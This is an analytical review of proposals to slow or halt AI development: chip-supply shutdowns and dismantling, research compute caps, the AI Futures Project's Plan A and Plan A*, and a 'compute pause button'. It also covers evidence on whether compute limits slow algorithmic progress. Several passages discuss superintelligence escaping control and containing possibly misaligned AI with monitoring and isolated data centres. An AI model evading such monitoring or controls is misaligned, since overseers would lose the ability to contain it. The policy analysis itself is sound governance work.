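*What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, takes a position between Krueger's and the draft treaty's. It proposes stopping AI chip production, monitoring existing chips and banning research into better algorithms. It estimates that even a technologically advanced country would need more than a decade to rebuild the supply chain.

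Supporters of dismantling think it would make research bans less necessary, because a new method is of little use without the hardware to run it at scale, and governments can watch for a new chip factory much more easily than for a new idea. Krueger also fears that if governments leave the hardware alone, they will drift towards mass surveillance as dangerous systems become cheaper to build. Dismantling is the only proposal discussed so far that reduces the available compute, so under the accounting rule it can offset progress in methods.

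How long dismantling chips could replace a ban on research depends on the size of the cut and the pace of research. If governments eliminated 99.9% of the world's AI chips, methods improving threefold a year would make up for the loss in a little over six years. At 1.7-fold a year, they would take thirteen. One supporter guesses that heavy limits on the supply of chips could sustain a halt for 15 to 30 years without a research ban. After a thousandfold cut, the halt would last 15 years if methods improved about 1.6-fold a year and 30 years if they improved about 1.3-fold. So dismantling could replace a research ban for a long halt only if the chip shortage slowed research a great deal, which supporters of dismantling expect.

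The proposal is also vague about how much chipmaking capacity governments would have to destroy. Krueger says consumers would give up little except AI, because phones and laptops have barely improved in recent years. But some of the factories that make AI chips also make phone chips. If governments only stopped those factories from making AI chips, a country could convert them back, and the delay would be shorter than a decade. To get the full decade, governments would have to destroy factories and machines used for much more than AI.

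The AI Futures Project raises a different objection, based on its own Plan A. In this scenario, published in July 2026, the United States and China slow AI development and, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported, delay superintelligence to 2040. Governments would regulate large clusters and make companies publish their research, and open projects would keep advancing slowly. A covert project with 100,000 chips would gain its owner little, because the open projects would be far ahead of it. After dismantling, the same project might be the most advanced in the world. The group imagines governments still arguing in 2040 about how to restart AI safely, while a hidden team that has improved its methods tenfold or a hundredfold since 2030 is a few years from automating AI research.

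Rodriguez and Cox, summarising Plan A, say that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that governments could require owners to declare. If a country hid the remaining 1% and governments destroyed everything else, the hidden chips would be nearly all the AI computing left. A hidden stock of 100,000 chips is plausible, since Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Using them together in secret would be harder, because intelligence agencies can probably find a site with 10,000 chips.

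How much this matters depends on which danger one fears. The AI Futures Project worries here about the strategic advantage a covert project would give one country over the rest, and that advantage does grow as everyone else's computing disappears. MIRI mainly fears that a superintelligence built by anyone would escape control. On that view the danger comes from the absolute number of hidden chips, which dismantling doesn't increase. Dismantling might even reduce the danger, because a covert project would have to discover more for itself than under Plan A, where it could read all the published research. It would also struggle to replace chips as they failed, although careful owners could probably run them for longer than companies do now.

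The AI Futures Project doesn't regard its objection as decisive. It says dismantling might be as good as Plan A or better, and that its own models of covert projects don't make the answer obvious.

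## The case for partial limits at a few chokepoints

MIRI and Krueger would stop nearly all AI development. Other supporters of slower progress would let it continue under limits at a few chokepoints, stages of the AI supply chain run by so few firms or sites that controlling them affects everyone downstream. These supporters accept that some inputs will keep growing and some overhang will build up. Their proposals differ in which inputs they restrict and how they release the overhang.

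### Why chips are the usual target

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) names Nvidia and Huawei as designers and TSMC, Intel and China's SMIC as manufacturers, and notes that all such companies are in the United States, China or places that depend heavily on one of the two. The stages before manufacturing also involve few companies. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) lists equipment and materials that governments could register and track, including lithography machines, chip-design software, the masks that carry a chip's pattern, and the machines that bond memory to processors.

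Finished chips are also fairly easy to find. Most are in data centres that use as much electricity as a power plant produces, and sales records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC show where many of the others went. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could locate 98.5% of existing chips this way. Since chips last only a few years, a government that controls production will eventually control most of the stock too.

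Algorithms are much harder to control because anyone can copy them. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A gives a hypothetical example. An Indian company publishes a paper about a training dataset that supposedly makes its chatbot smoother to use. Academics suspect that the dataset also made the model more capable and that the paper leaves out important details. By the time American regulators raise this with Indian regulators, European and American companies have copied the method, and nobody thinks the matter is worth a diplomatic fight. The commenter doubts that this kind of regulation could slow research by more than half, but would trust governments to control chips, factories and lithography machines.

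The story proves nothing about how real regulators would behave, but it does illustrate a practical difference between chips and new methods. An inspector can count the chips in a building, but someone usually has to train a model with a new method to judge how much it adds, and by then the method may have spread.

### A rising cap on research compute

felipecalerof begins with the question of when extra time is most valuable. He uses the term "critical window" for the range of capabilities where AI is close enough to a danger for researchers to study it properly but not yet seriously dangerous. A six-month pause long before the window adds no time inside it, because developers later pass through it at the usual speed, or faster if they are still catching up. Limits have to be in force during the window to help, and nobody knows exactly where it begins. He therefore prefers limits that governments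 can tighten or loosen as they learn more. He would still accept a complete pause in some cases, for example if a danger would arrive suddenly and with no useful warning signs.

He would cap the total compute that each company may use for research in a year. Companies below the cap would pay a tax that rises as they approach it, starting at a level of compute high enough to exempt small firms. A separate cap would limit the FLOP used in any single training run.

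The separate cap matters because final training runs use only about 10% of a company's research compute, by his estimate. The rest goes on experiments, generated data and failed runs, and he thinks most improvements in method come from this work. A pause that limits only large runs would leave about nine tenths of research compute unrestricted. If only research compute were capped, a company could give up its experiments and put everything into one run ten times the usual size. The 10% figure is not well established, because it comes from an estimate for one company in one year, with some support from the accounts of smaller Chinese companies.

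felipecalerof wants both a tax and a cap because he has different harms in mind. A cap suits harms that arrive suddenly past some level of capability, since it fixes the quantity directly. A tax suits harms that grow smoothly, such as social disruption, and lets the most valuable research continue. The tax also lets some overhang out without any decision by a regulator. As methods improve, research compute becomes worth more, so companies pay the tax and do more research. For the same reason, the tax becomes a weaker brake each year unless governments raise it.

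Under felipecalerof's proposal, chip factories, data centres and commercial AI services could all keep growing. He would not limit the factories because he thinks the damage to the rest of the economy would be overwhelming, and he opposes a ban on new data centres because it would hurt ordinary uses as much as research. Since chips would pile up, he would raise the caps over time. A company could also earn a higher cap by winning approval for a safety case, a documented argument that it can manage the risks of faster progress. Officials may be too slow to make these decisions well, so he suggests either a preset schedule that they could override or automatic triggers that tighten the limits.

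He thinks overhang is a problem even if governments never lift the limits suddenly. As the overhang grows, reaching the forbidden level becomes cheaper, so more countries and companies can break the rules, and each would gain more by doing so.

Governments can control how quickly developers use up an overhang by raising the cap gradually, but progress will be unusually fast during that period unless growth in hardware or methods slows. Suppose governments fix the cap on training runs for three years while available compute grows 2.5-fold a year, leaving an overhang of about 16-fold. If they then raise the cap fivefold a year, the overhang halves each year and is gone after four. With methods improving threefold a year, permitted effective compute grows 15-fold a year during those four years, twice the rate before the pause.

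felipecalerof's point that weak demand would slow hardware progress applies only to long limits. Chipmakers get better and cheaper by producing in large volumes, so five years of low sales would hold them back, but a six-month pause would not. He also argues that the AI industry is short of compute, so few chips would be idle and less overhang would build up. That argument doesn't work for overhang as defined here, because a company can move chips from serving customers to training as soon as governments lift the limits. A shortage that kept factories at full capacity would make this overhang grow faster. He says it is hard to be confident about any of these effects.

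He acknowledges weaknesses in his proposal. A dishonest company could record research as customer service. Regulators could check by taking the company's total compute and subtracting the compute used for customers, but that figure would also come from the company. The cap on single runs helps here, because a large training run is harder to disguise than thousands of small experiments. A company could also split itself into several, so regulators would have to add up the compute of related firms. Some activities, such as generating artificial data, are hard to classify, and he would count as research any that the company controls and that benefit its research. Caps on each company also restrict only the leaders. Followers would catch up, partly by using published research, and he accepts that governments might need a cap on the whole field.

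### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* sets out Plan A as a year-by-year story. The project presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction, although the story's Chinese government is meant to behave as the real one would. As hardlyworking1 explains in *Executive summary*, the United States and China first declare their computing infrastructure and halt all new training runs while they negotiate, then restart training under joint rules.

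The two countries place inspectors in chip factories, which may sell only to licensed customers. They move nearly all existing chips into registered data centres, where each side can monitor what the other's chips are doing. The monitoring technology isn't ready and, according to Astral Codex Ten, would take one or two years to develop. From the early 2030s, existing companies train stronger systems in these data centres, under a capability ceiling that both governments raise at the same rate. People in every country can use these systems.

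In the mid-2030s, the governments stop raising the ceiling when AI systems reach the level of the most able human experts. They keep it there until about 2040, while very large numbers of these systems work on alignment. They choose this level because the project thinks guards, monitoring and isolated data centres could contain systems of that ability even if some had bad goals, but could not contain a superintelligence.

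The project wouldn't slow progress for longer because its team expects the agreement to fail eventually. Astral Codex Ten cites the American and Russian nuclear arms treaties, which lasted a few decades before the last of them expired in 2026. In the comments on Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* (2026), someone who appears to belong to the team estimates about a 50% chance that Plan A's agreement would collapse or weaken badly by 2040. If that estimate is right, the size of the overhang in the 2030s would matter a lot, because the governments would have only an even chance of controlling its release.

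Plan A deliberately lets compute grow. Governments try to get most capability gains from larger training runs while holding back better methods. Companies must publish their algorithms, and governments decide which ones are too dangerous to use. Publication is also meant to discourage research, since companies can't keep their discoveries to themselves. According to a commenter in the AI Futures Project's discussion, a member of the team has since agreed that publication won't do enough and that regulation will have to provide most of the slowdown.

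There are two main reasons to prefer AI progress from more compute over progress from more efficient methods. Governments can inspect or destroy a data centre, but they can't withdraw a method once researchers have published it. Larger models may also be safer than more efficient ones. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson explains that a large model can reason in words people can read, while some more efficient designs would reason in "neuralese", an internal code people can't read.

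Davidson supports slowing down but thinks Plan A builds up too much overhang. In the scenario, the world's AI computing grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, then between 1.3-fold and twofold a year from 2034 to 2040. It becomes about 100 times larger by 2033 and 100 times larger again by 2040. Banned methods also accumulate in public, so anyone who breaks the agreement can use them immediately, and more companies and countries have enough hardware to do so.

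The project estimates that ten times more compute makes AI-driven AI research about five times faster. From this, Davidson calculates that a breakdown in 2040 could make such research about 600 times faster than it would have been in 2030, so a year's progress would take less than a day. A commenter on *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objects that some experiments take a fixed time however many chips are available, so nobody could compress a year's progress that much. This is a good reason to reject the figure of 600, but a far smaller speed-up could still leave governments too little time to react.

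Plan A proposes making the compute easy to destroy. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would build its own in Canada. Each country's chips would need regular coded messages from the other country to keep working. If the agreement failed, each side would destroy or disable the other's computing. Plan A calls this "mutually assured compute destruction". It would remove most of the hardware overhang at the moment of an unplanned release, which no rising ceiling can do.

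Davidson doubts that threatening to destroy a violator's data centres would work. Inspectors would have to notice a violation and the other side would have to respond almost immediately, because a delay of even a few days could give the violator time to build a superintelligence. The violator could also have prepared to defend its data centres. His main doubt is whether a government would choose to act. The fear of retaliation that discourages attacks under nuclear deterrence would here discourage a government from destroying a violator's data centres, since it would lose its own. China would have a further reason to hesitate, because mutual destruction would leave it with about a tenth of America's computing. In the scenario, China has 20% of the world's computing in 2040 and America has 35%, but China has only 8% of the chips in storage, while America has 80%. Both sides would also have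 to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up much of the economy.

The project partly accepts this. According to hardlyworking1, project member Thomas Larsen writes in a supplement that building more data centres makes sense only if fast scaling brings large benefits, monitoring works and the threat of destruction is reliable. Nobody has demonstrated the last two, so Plan A's choice to let compute grow depends on technology and political commitments that don't yet exist.

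### Plan A*

In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter describes a variant called "Plan A*", which keeps much of Plan A but limits the supply of chips instead of building more data centres. Governments don't try to stop research, but they expect methods to improve more slowly because researchers have less computing for experiments. The commenter guesses that in many scenarios, limits on chips could gain 15 to 30 years without a research ban.

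Plan A assumes that without a deal, superintelligence would arrive in 2030. At the usual rate of 7.5-fold a year, effective compute would grow about 3,200-fold in the four years before then. If governments froze the world's chip stock at the start of those four years, better methods would have to supply the whole increase.

- If methods improve threefold a year, the growth takes a little over seven years, a gain of about three.
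- At 1.7-fold a year it takes about 15 years, a gain of 11.
- For a gain of 15 years, methods can improve only about 1.5-fold a year, and for a gain of 30 years only about 1.3-fold.

The claim is therefore plausible only if the chip shortage slows research to well under half its usual speed, or if the chip stock shrinks. With a tenth of the chips, rates of about 1.7-fold and 1.4-fold a year would be low enough. Timing also matters. If governments wait until one year before superintelligence would have arrived and then freeze the stock, research at 1.7-fold a year would close the gap in less than four years.

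Better methods go into permitted systems as soon as researchers find them, so very little unused progress builds up under Plan A*. Chips can't cause a sudden jump either, because there are no spare ones and factories would need time to make more.

Forethought's alternative to Plan A is close to Plan A*. Davidson would ban new data centres and chip factories and then slowly allow better software. He isn't sure that this is safer, but thinks it is the better place to start because governments could reverse it. If they later found that more efficient models were too hard to understand, they could build data centres and go back to larger models. A government that started with Plan A and found that its monitoring didn't work would have to destroy very expensive equipment, and the owners would fight this.

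The drawback of this approach is that capability would grow through software, the input that governments control least. Software improvements can leak to covert projects, while hardware improvements mostly can't. Davidson suggests better security and favouring methods that work only at very large scale. Another commenter in the AI Futures Project's discussion argues in favour of Plan A* that, because Plan A adds compute and suppresses methods, an unexpected breakthrough under Plan A would have far more hardware to run on than in a world with few chips.

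felipecalerof's objection to limits on factories applies here too. Plan A* would make computing more expensive for companies that have nothing to do with frontier AI, and scientific programs such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, use the same kinds of chip. Supporters have to show that the extra years are worth this loss.

### The compute pause button

Al Ramiah and colleagues describe a set of controls that would let governments stop training runs above a chosen size. They did the work through AI Safety Camp, a research programme, and one of them is from PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt. They aim to set out what a pause would need, and don't claim that governments are ready to use these controls.

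Some of the controls would act on the chips themselves. Under "offline licensing", each chip would stop after a set number of floating-point operations (FLOP) until its owner obtained a new licence. Software updates could add this to existing chips within about a year, but a skilled owner could probably defeat it. A more secure version would seal each chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that counts its operations. That would take several years of research, and a developer could still evade a limit on individual chips by dividing a large run into many small ones.

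Another control would limit how fast chips exchange data, which would make large clusters less useful. Al Ramiah and colleagues are sceptical of it and would use it only with other controls that count total compute, because researchers at Google DeepMind have trained models of similar quality with about a hundredth of the communication that such training used to need.

The remaining controls cover chips from the factory to the user. Factories would report their output to an international register, and each chip would have an identity code that inspectors could trace through every sale. Cloud companies, which rent out computing, would have to check the identity and plans of large customers, as banks do. Governments would restrict exports and set production quotas. Al Ramiah and colleagues point to the quotas of the US Drug Enforcement Administration, which sets yearly limits on the manufacture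 of controlled drugs according to expected legitimate need.

Better methods would make any fixed threshold obsolete, so an expert panel would lower it whenever tests of general ability showed that a new model matched an older one with much less compute. The threshold would then work much like a fixed capability ceiling and create the same overhang. The paper doesn't discuss overhang or how governments would end the pause.

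The same equipment could still release overhang gradually. If governments can issue every chip a FLOP budget, they can raise the budgets slightly each month, and do the same with production quotas. The pause button could therefore enforce a slowdown as well as a halt, although Al Ramiah and colleagues leave the schedule to others. Tamper-proof budgets might even make a gradual release more reliable than under the other designs, since developers couldn't get ahead of the schedule by breaking a promise.

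### What the accounting rule gives

The table applies the accounting rule to each design, starting with no overhang. felipecalerof doesn't say how fast his caps should rise, so the first row assumes governments raise the cap on single runs 1.5-fold a year. The second row assumes Plan A's governments let developers use all the new compute and none of the new methods, which is stricter than the plan itself. The table shows the pause button with and without production quotas. Two columns give the overhang, one for methods that improve 1.7-fold a year (about half the usual speed) and one for the usual threefold. The last column gives the range of growth in permitted effective compute across those two rates.

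| Design | Period | Growth of available compute per year | Overhang, methods at 1.7x | Overhang, methods at 3x | Gain in permitted effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research cap, with run cap rising 1.5x a year | 3 years | 2.5x | 4.6x | 4.6x | 17x to 91x |
| Plan A, while the ceiling rises | 3 years | 5x | 4.9x | 27x | 125x |
| Plan A, during the pause at top-human level | 5 years | 1.6x | about 140x | about 2,400x | none |
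| Plan A*, with a frozen chip stock | 3 years | 1x | none | none | 4.9x to 27x |
| Pause button, threshold lowered as methods improve, no quotas | 3 years | 2.5x | 77x | 420x | none |
| Pause button with quotas that only replace old chips | 3 years | 1x | 4.9x | 27x | none |

The overhang under Plan A* and the research cap is the same in both columns because developers are allowed to use better methods as soon as they appear. If limits on compute turn out not to slow research, the overhang under these designs doesn't grow, but AI progresses faster during the limits. Plan A and the pause button keep capability where governments want it, but their overhang depends heavily on how fast researchers find new methods.

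The five-year pause in Plan A produces the largest figures, even though chip growth has slowed by then. The true figures could be larger still, because the permitted systems would be as capable as the best human researchers, and governments would have to stop them from speeding up AI research. If both sides actually destroyed 99% of their computing when the agreement failed, the overhang of 140 would fall to about 1.4 and the overhang of 2,400 to 24. A considerable overhang would remain at the higher rate because destroying data centres would not remove published methods.

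The figure for the research cap depends on governments choosing a reasonable rate of increase. If the cap rises 1.5-fold a year, the overhang is less than a third of the 16-fold overhang that a fixed cap leaves. If weak demand also slowed hardware growth from 2.5-fold to 1.5-fold a year, as felipecalerof thinks might happen under long limits, the overhang would disappear. The rule doesn't include the experiments that companies couldn't run. After release they could run many at once, and methods might improve unusually fast for a while.

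### Where partial limits still need worldwide reach

felipecalerof's design needs the least international agreement. He thinks the United States could adopt it alone if its lead over China became wide enough, but a lead would not last long under these limits. Suppose American developers are one year ahead, and their permitted effective compute grows 2.55-fold a year, as in the first row of the table at the slower rate, while their rivals' grows 7.5-fold. The rivals draw level in less than two years, and sooner if they can read American research. Alone, one country could use the proposal for a short slowdown at a critical moment. Anything longer would need other countries with large AI industries to set similar caps.

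The other designs depend on control of the world's chip supply. Countries such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would have to cooperate, because they make chipmaking machines, memory or chips. Export controls by these countries and the United States could slow everyone else, but they couldn't directly limit what Huawei designs or SMIC makes. Al Ramiah and colleagues give the Wassenaar Arrangement as a model for the early stages, but say voluntary rules of this kind would not be enough for AI. Under the arrangement, 42 states, not including China, coordinate their controls on military and sensitive technology.

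That is why Plan A centres on an agreement between the United States and China. Astral Codex Ten suggests that other countries could join later, more as observers than as voting members, because none of them could do much with AI without the two leaders. These countries would accept the rules in return for access to the systems, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth. China would supposedly agree because it is behind and would benefit from a deal that enforces a tie. Some critics Mowshowitz cites think there may be no deal that both sides could accept, since China would refuse permanent inferiority and the United States would insist on keeping its lead. Mowshowitz agrees that a deal would be difficult, but points out that peace treaties have often looked impossible until shortly before the parties signed them.

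Plan A also needs worldwide rules for research, because a country outside them could use the published methods that members had banned. Plan A* bans no methods, so it avoids this problem. It needs a worldwide limit on advanced chips, but researchers in countries that had not signed could work and publish freely without undermining the plan. None of the four designs would have to cover ordinary computers at the start.

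## Does limiting compute also slow research and data?

If the chip stock is frozen, how much overhang builds up depends on whether research also slows. Critics of a pause mostly expect that it wouldn't, while supporters of Plan A* expect that it would. They disagree about how much researchers depend on experiment compute, the part of research compute that developers use to test ideas.

How much a compute limit slows research depends on the type of limit. A cap on single training runs doesn't restrict experiments. If the stock of chips were frozen, companies could for a while move chips from serving customers to running experiments. Most estimates of the slowdown assume that experiments stay at a fixed level, and only a cap on total research compute, like felipecalerof's, would reliably keep them there.

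### What past discoveries cost

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett of MIRI (not the Matthew Barnett of the 2023 debate) estimated how many existing methods researchers could have found under a strict cap on compute. He listed 36 pretraining methods used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. For each method, he added up the operations used to train every model for the paper that introduced it, and noted the speed of the hardware.

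Many of the methods took little compute to develop. The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips. A single H100 could repeat them in about a day, and they used 1/250 of the compute at which MIRI's draft treaty would require approval. Nine of the 36 methods needed almost no operations, because they do the same mathematics faster and can be checked without training a whole model. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware for a short time. ZeRO, a way of spreading a large model over many chips, was tested on the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

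Peter Barnett then applied two caps to the list. One limited total operations to the amount used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and the other limited hardware to eight H100s. Either would have ruled out only about half of the methods. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries. MIRI's treaty would leave clusters up to twice the size of his hardware cap unregistered, so his result supports the treaty's direct restrictions on research.

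His estimates could be wrong in either direction. Published papers leave out most failed experiments and often the later work of checking that a method still helps in a large model. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic may also have found methods that needed more computing and never published them. On the other hand, researchers under a cap would run smaller tests, stop the poor ones early and look for ideas that need less computing.

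New methods are also taking more compute. Among those that needed a significant number of operations, the total has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If that growth continued, the median new method in 2028 would take about 10^24 FLOP and 1,000 H100s, and a cap at that level might slow research. But the trend doesn't show whether later ideas needed more compute or researchers had more to use.

### Methods that only pay off at scale

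Peter Barnett counted methods but did not measure how much each one helped. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* measured this by training small models and swapping their modern parts for older ones. Most individual changes saved less than half of the compute. Together, they made a modern transformer 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the type of network that language models used before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times.

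The researchers then trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes. The transformer was about 8 times as efficient at reaching an easy target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. Extrapolating this trend to about 10^22 FLOP, the scale of notable models in 2023, gives an advantage of about 350 times. A 2022 correction to how developers divide extra compute between a larger model and more text also became more valuable with scale. The researchers estimate that the transformer and this correction together produced 88% of the progress they could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale.

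The paper concludes that limits on compute, including legal ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress, because some methods produce large gains only in large runs. Without such runs, developers can't benefit from these methods and may not notice them, since the gains look modest in small tests.

Only the second reason reduces overhang. If researchers know a method but lack the compute to benefit from it, they can get its full value as soon as governments lift the limits. The accounting rule doesn't capture this because it uses one value of A for both permitted and forbidden systems. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates from the same research of 1.5-fold yearly progress at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. With those figures, a FLOP cap would leave an overhang of about 70 after three years instead of 16. This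 is an extreme case in which the cap is so low that permitted runs are tiny. The difference would be much smaller for a cap near the frontier.

The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the figure of 350 is a long extrapolation. It also depends on how well the researchers tuned a type of network that few people now use. The study stops at 2023 and leaves out reasoning models.

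Extrapolating from history might also overstate how much a freeze would slow research. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers may have found methods suited to large scale because they were scaling up and had little reason to look for others. During a freeze, researchers would have a strong reason to look for methods that work well on the chips they already had.

### Small experiments and the next paradigm

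Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2025 that progress towards human-level AI depends mainly on people who experiment with toy models and publish their results and code. He expects a new paradigm, a basic approach different from today's language models. He thinks that once people know how it works, tens of thousands of groups around the world will be able to train a superintelligence. If he is right, limits on large computers would barely affect the research that matters most.

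The transformer is good evidence for part of his view. It came from a small experiment, and Google published it. But its advantage in the early small tests was modest, and it took years of scaling to show how much it could do. Replying to similar arguments, a contributor to the discussion of data-centre bans says that people who had the recipe for a superintelligence could eventually fit it into a single data centre, but that finding the recipe there would be much harder.

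Past data can't settle this, because the eleven years that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* covers include only one architecture change on the scale of the transformer, and average growth rates are a poor guide to such changes. Progress on ordinary methods could slow a great deal during a pause, and one paper could still create a much larger overhang.

### How much a freeze would slow progress

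*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how slower compute growth would affect what AI systems can do. It measures ability by time horizon, a metric from the research organisation METR. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that the model completes 50% of the time.

1. The horizon depends on the effective compute of the training run.
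2. Improvement in algorithms depends on experiment compute and on how hard new ideas have become to find. If experiment compute grows steadily, algorithmic efficiency settles into steady growth in proportion to it.
3. Between 2019 and 2025, both the horizon and total research compute grew at steady rates. So a 1% increase in training compute must always have lengthened the horizon by about the same percentage.
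4. The growth of the horizon is therefore proportional to the growth of compute:

growth of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1%. λ measures how much faster research goes with more experiment compute, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The formula assumes that developers keep dividing their compute between experiments and training in the same proportions. If compute grows half as fast, the horizon also grows half as fast. Taken literally, the formula implies that if compute stopped growing, the horizon would eventually stop growing too.

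To check the third step, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The horizon rose with compute in nearly the same way in both families, and a single slope explained about 91% of the variation, or 95% after a correction for how the models were trained. They call this consistent with the theory but not decisive. The evidence comes from only two families, and the relationship flattens somewhat for the largest models.

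If OpenAI's spending slows around 2028, as it forecasts, models with a 50% chance of completing a month-long task are projected to arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the projected delay is seven years.

The result depends on the main model's assumption that experiment compute is the only input to research, so more or better researchers, human or AI, make no difference. Whitfill and colleagues state that this assumption rules out a software-only feedback loop, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster on the same chips. Their paper is therefore not evidence against such a loop. They also sketch a version with human researchers, in which the result still holds if the workforce slows down along with compute.

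A calculation with the AI Futures Project's forecasting model gives researchers a larger role. One of the model's developers presented it in a 2026 online discussion of Senator Bernie Sanders's plan to stop the construction of new data centres. In the model, which draws on interviews and surveys, ten times more experiment compute produces about 2.5 times more research effort. A hundred times more coding labour only about doubles research effort, but the developer raised this to threefold to allow for additional researchers. Experiment compute is growing about threefold a year and staff about twofold, and the project expects both to slow by 2030. On these figures, experiment compute supplies about 70% of the growth in research effort. If it stopped growing, software would eventually improve at about 30% of its usual speed.

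That drop takes years because a freeze doesn't reduce the number of chips researchers already have. They fall behind only as they miss out on the growth they would otherwise have had. The developer estimates that software would improve at about half speed on average over the first dozen years.

In the full model, the delay depends heavily on when the freeze starts. Without a freeze, fully automated coding arrives in 2030 and superintelligence 1.33 years later. If experiment and training compute stop growing at the start of 2027, automated coding arrives in 2039 and superintelligence well over five years after that, a total delay of more than twelve years. If they stop growing at the start of 2029, automated coding arrives in March 2031 and superintelligence about four years later. The total delay is then also about four years. The claim that Plan A* could gain 15 to 30 years therefore looks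 plausible for an early freeze and optimistic for a late one. The calculation is informal and comes from an unreleased version of the model.

The table shows how fast algorithmic efficiency would grow under these assumptions if experiment compute stayed flat. It uses the simplest version of the research equation in Whitfill and colleagues (with β equal to 1), in which constant effort raises efficiency by the same amount each year instead of by the same factor. All three rows start with efficiency tripling each year.

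| Assumption about research | After three years | After ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Compute limits have no effect | 27x | about 59,000x |
| Growth in research effort falls to 30% of normal | about 7x | about 90x |
| Experiment compute is the only input | about 4x | about 12x |

If ideas get harder to find only half as quickly, the three-year figures in the last two rows become about 10 and 7. With a frozen chip stock and a fixed ceiling, these figures also equal the overhang. Limits on research compute could therefore cut the overhang after three years from 27 to between 4 and 10, and the overhang after ten years by far more. Some overhang would remain because, as the critics rightly say, methods would keep improving. It is harder to judge how much improvement would justify a separate ban on research, but this matters less the longer the freeze lasts.

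### Could AI researchers make up for missing chips?

These estimates could all overstate how much a freeze would slow progress if AI systems take over much of the research and start the software-only loop that Whitfill and colleagues leave out.

The type of limit also affects this loop. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models two separate ways better technology speeds up research: the same chips can do more AI research, and fewer tasks are left that only people can do. A capability ceiling would mostly block the second because it bans more capable systems, but it would not stop developers from running more copies of the permitted ones. Under Plan A*, which has no ceiling, both would operate.

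How far the loop could go depends on whether extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* and got opposite answers from two models. In their baseline model, compute and researchers are strong substitutes, so a lab short of chips could make up for it with more researchers. When they accounted for frontier experiments needing more compute every year, the two became strong complements, so extra researchers would achieve little without extra chips. Their data on compute and wages are limited, and Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

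Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, gives the fullest case that compute would not stop the loop early. It starts from the standard economic formula for combining labour and capital, in which a number called ρ describes how easily one input replaces the other. If ρ is negative and compute is fixed, research has a maximum speed, however many AI researchers there are. One estimate of ρ for American manufacturing is −0.4, which gives a maximum of about 6 times today's speed. At −0.2 the maximum is about 32 times, and at zero there is no maximum.

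Forethought thinks ρ for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0, for several reasons:

- Economists estimated ρ from small changes in the number of workers, and those estimates say nothing about smarter or faster ones. In one survey, eight AI researchers guessed that raising every colleague to the level of the best would speed progress about sixfold.
- More efficient algorithms make experiments cheaper, so the number of experiments can grow on the same chips.
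- Training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute for ten years. The number of experiments close to frontier size has therefore fallen, and yet progress hasn't slowed.

It gives a 10% to 40% chance of a software intelligence explosion, meaning that effective training compute rises at least 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware.

The argument from history is weaker than it looks because staff numbers at the leading labs doubled or tripled each year in the period that Cunningham and colleagues review. The extra researchers may have hidden the progress lost by running fewer large experiments. There is also evidence that some methods only prove useful at scale, which suggests that small experiments can't reveal everything. Forethought's point about smarter researchers is harder to answer, because nobody has observed a lab with thousands of researchers better than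 its best current ones.

Whichever value of ρ is right, a compute bottleneck might prevent an intelligence explosion without slowing research. In the manufacturing case, unlimited AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would improve software six times as fast as now, at least until ideas got harder to find. Someone who doubts there will be an intelligence explosion can therefore still think that a chip freeze would do little to slow research once AI systems can do most of it.

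### The 2026 evidence on AI doing AI research

Cunningham and colleagues calculate how strong the loop must be to speed itself up with labour, chips and every other outside input fixed, which is close to what a freeze would impose. They multiply three quantities and check whether the product exceeds 1. The first is the return to research, which is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. Both have grown about threefold a year, so they set it at 1. The second is how much a more capable model raises research effort. The third is how much better algorithms raise capability, which they put at 6.5 using Epoch AI's capability index. The loop therefore sustains itself if a one-point rise in the index increases research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. One point is the gap between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

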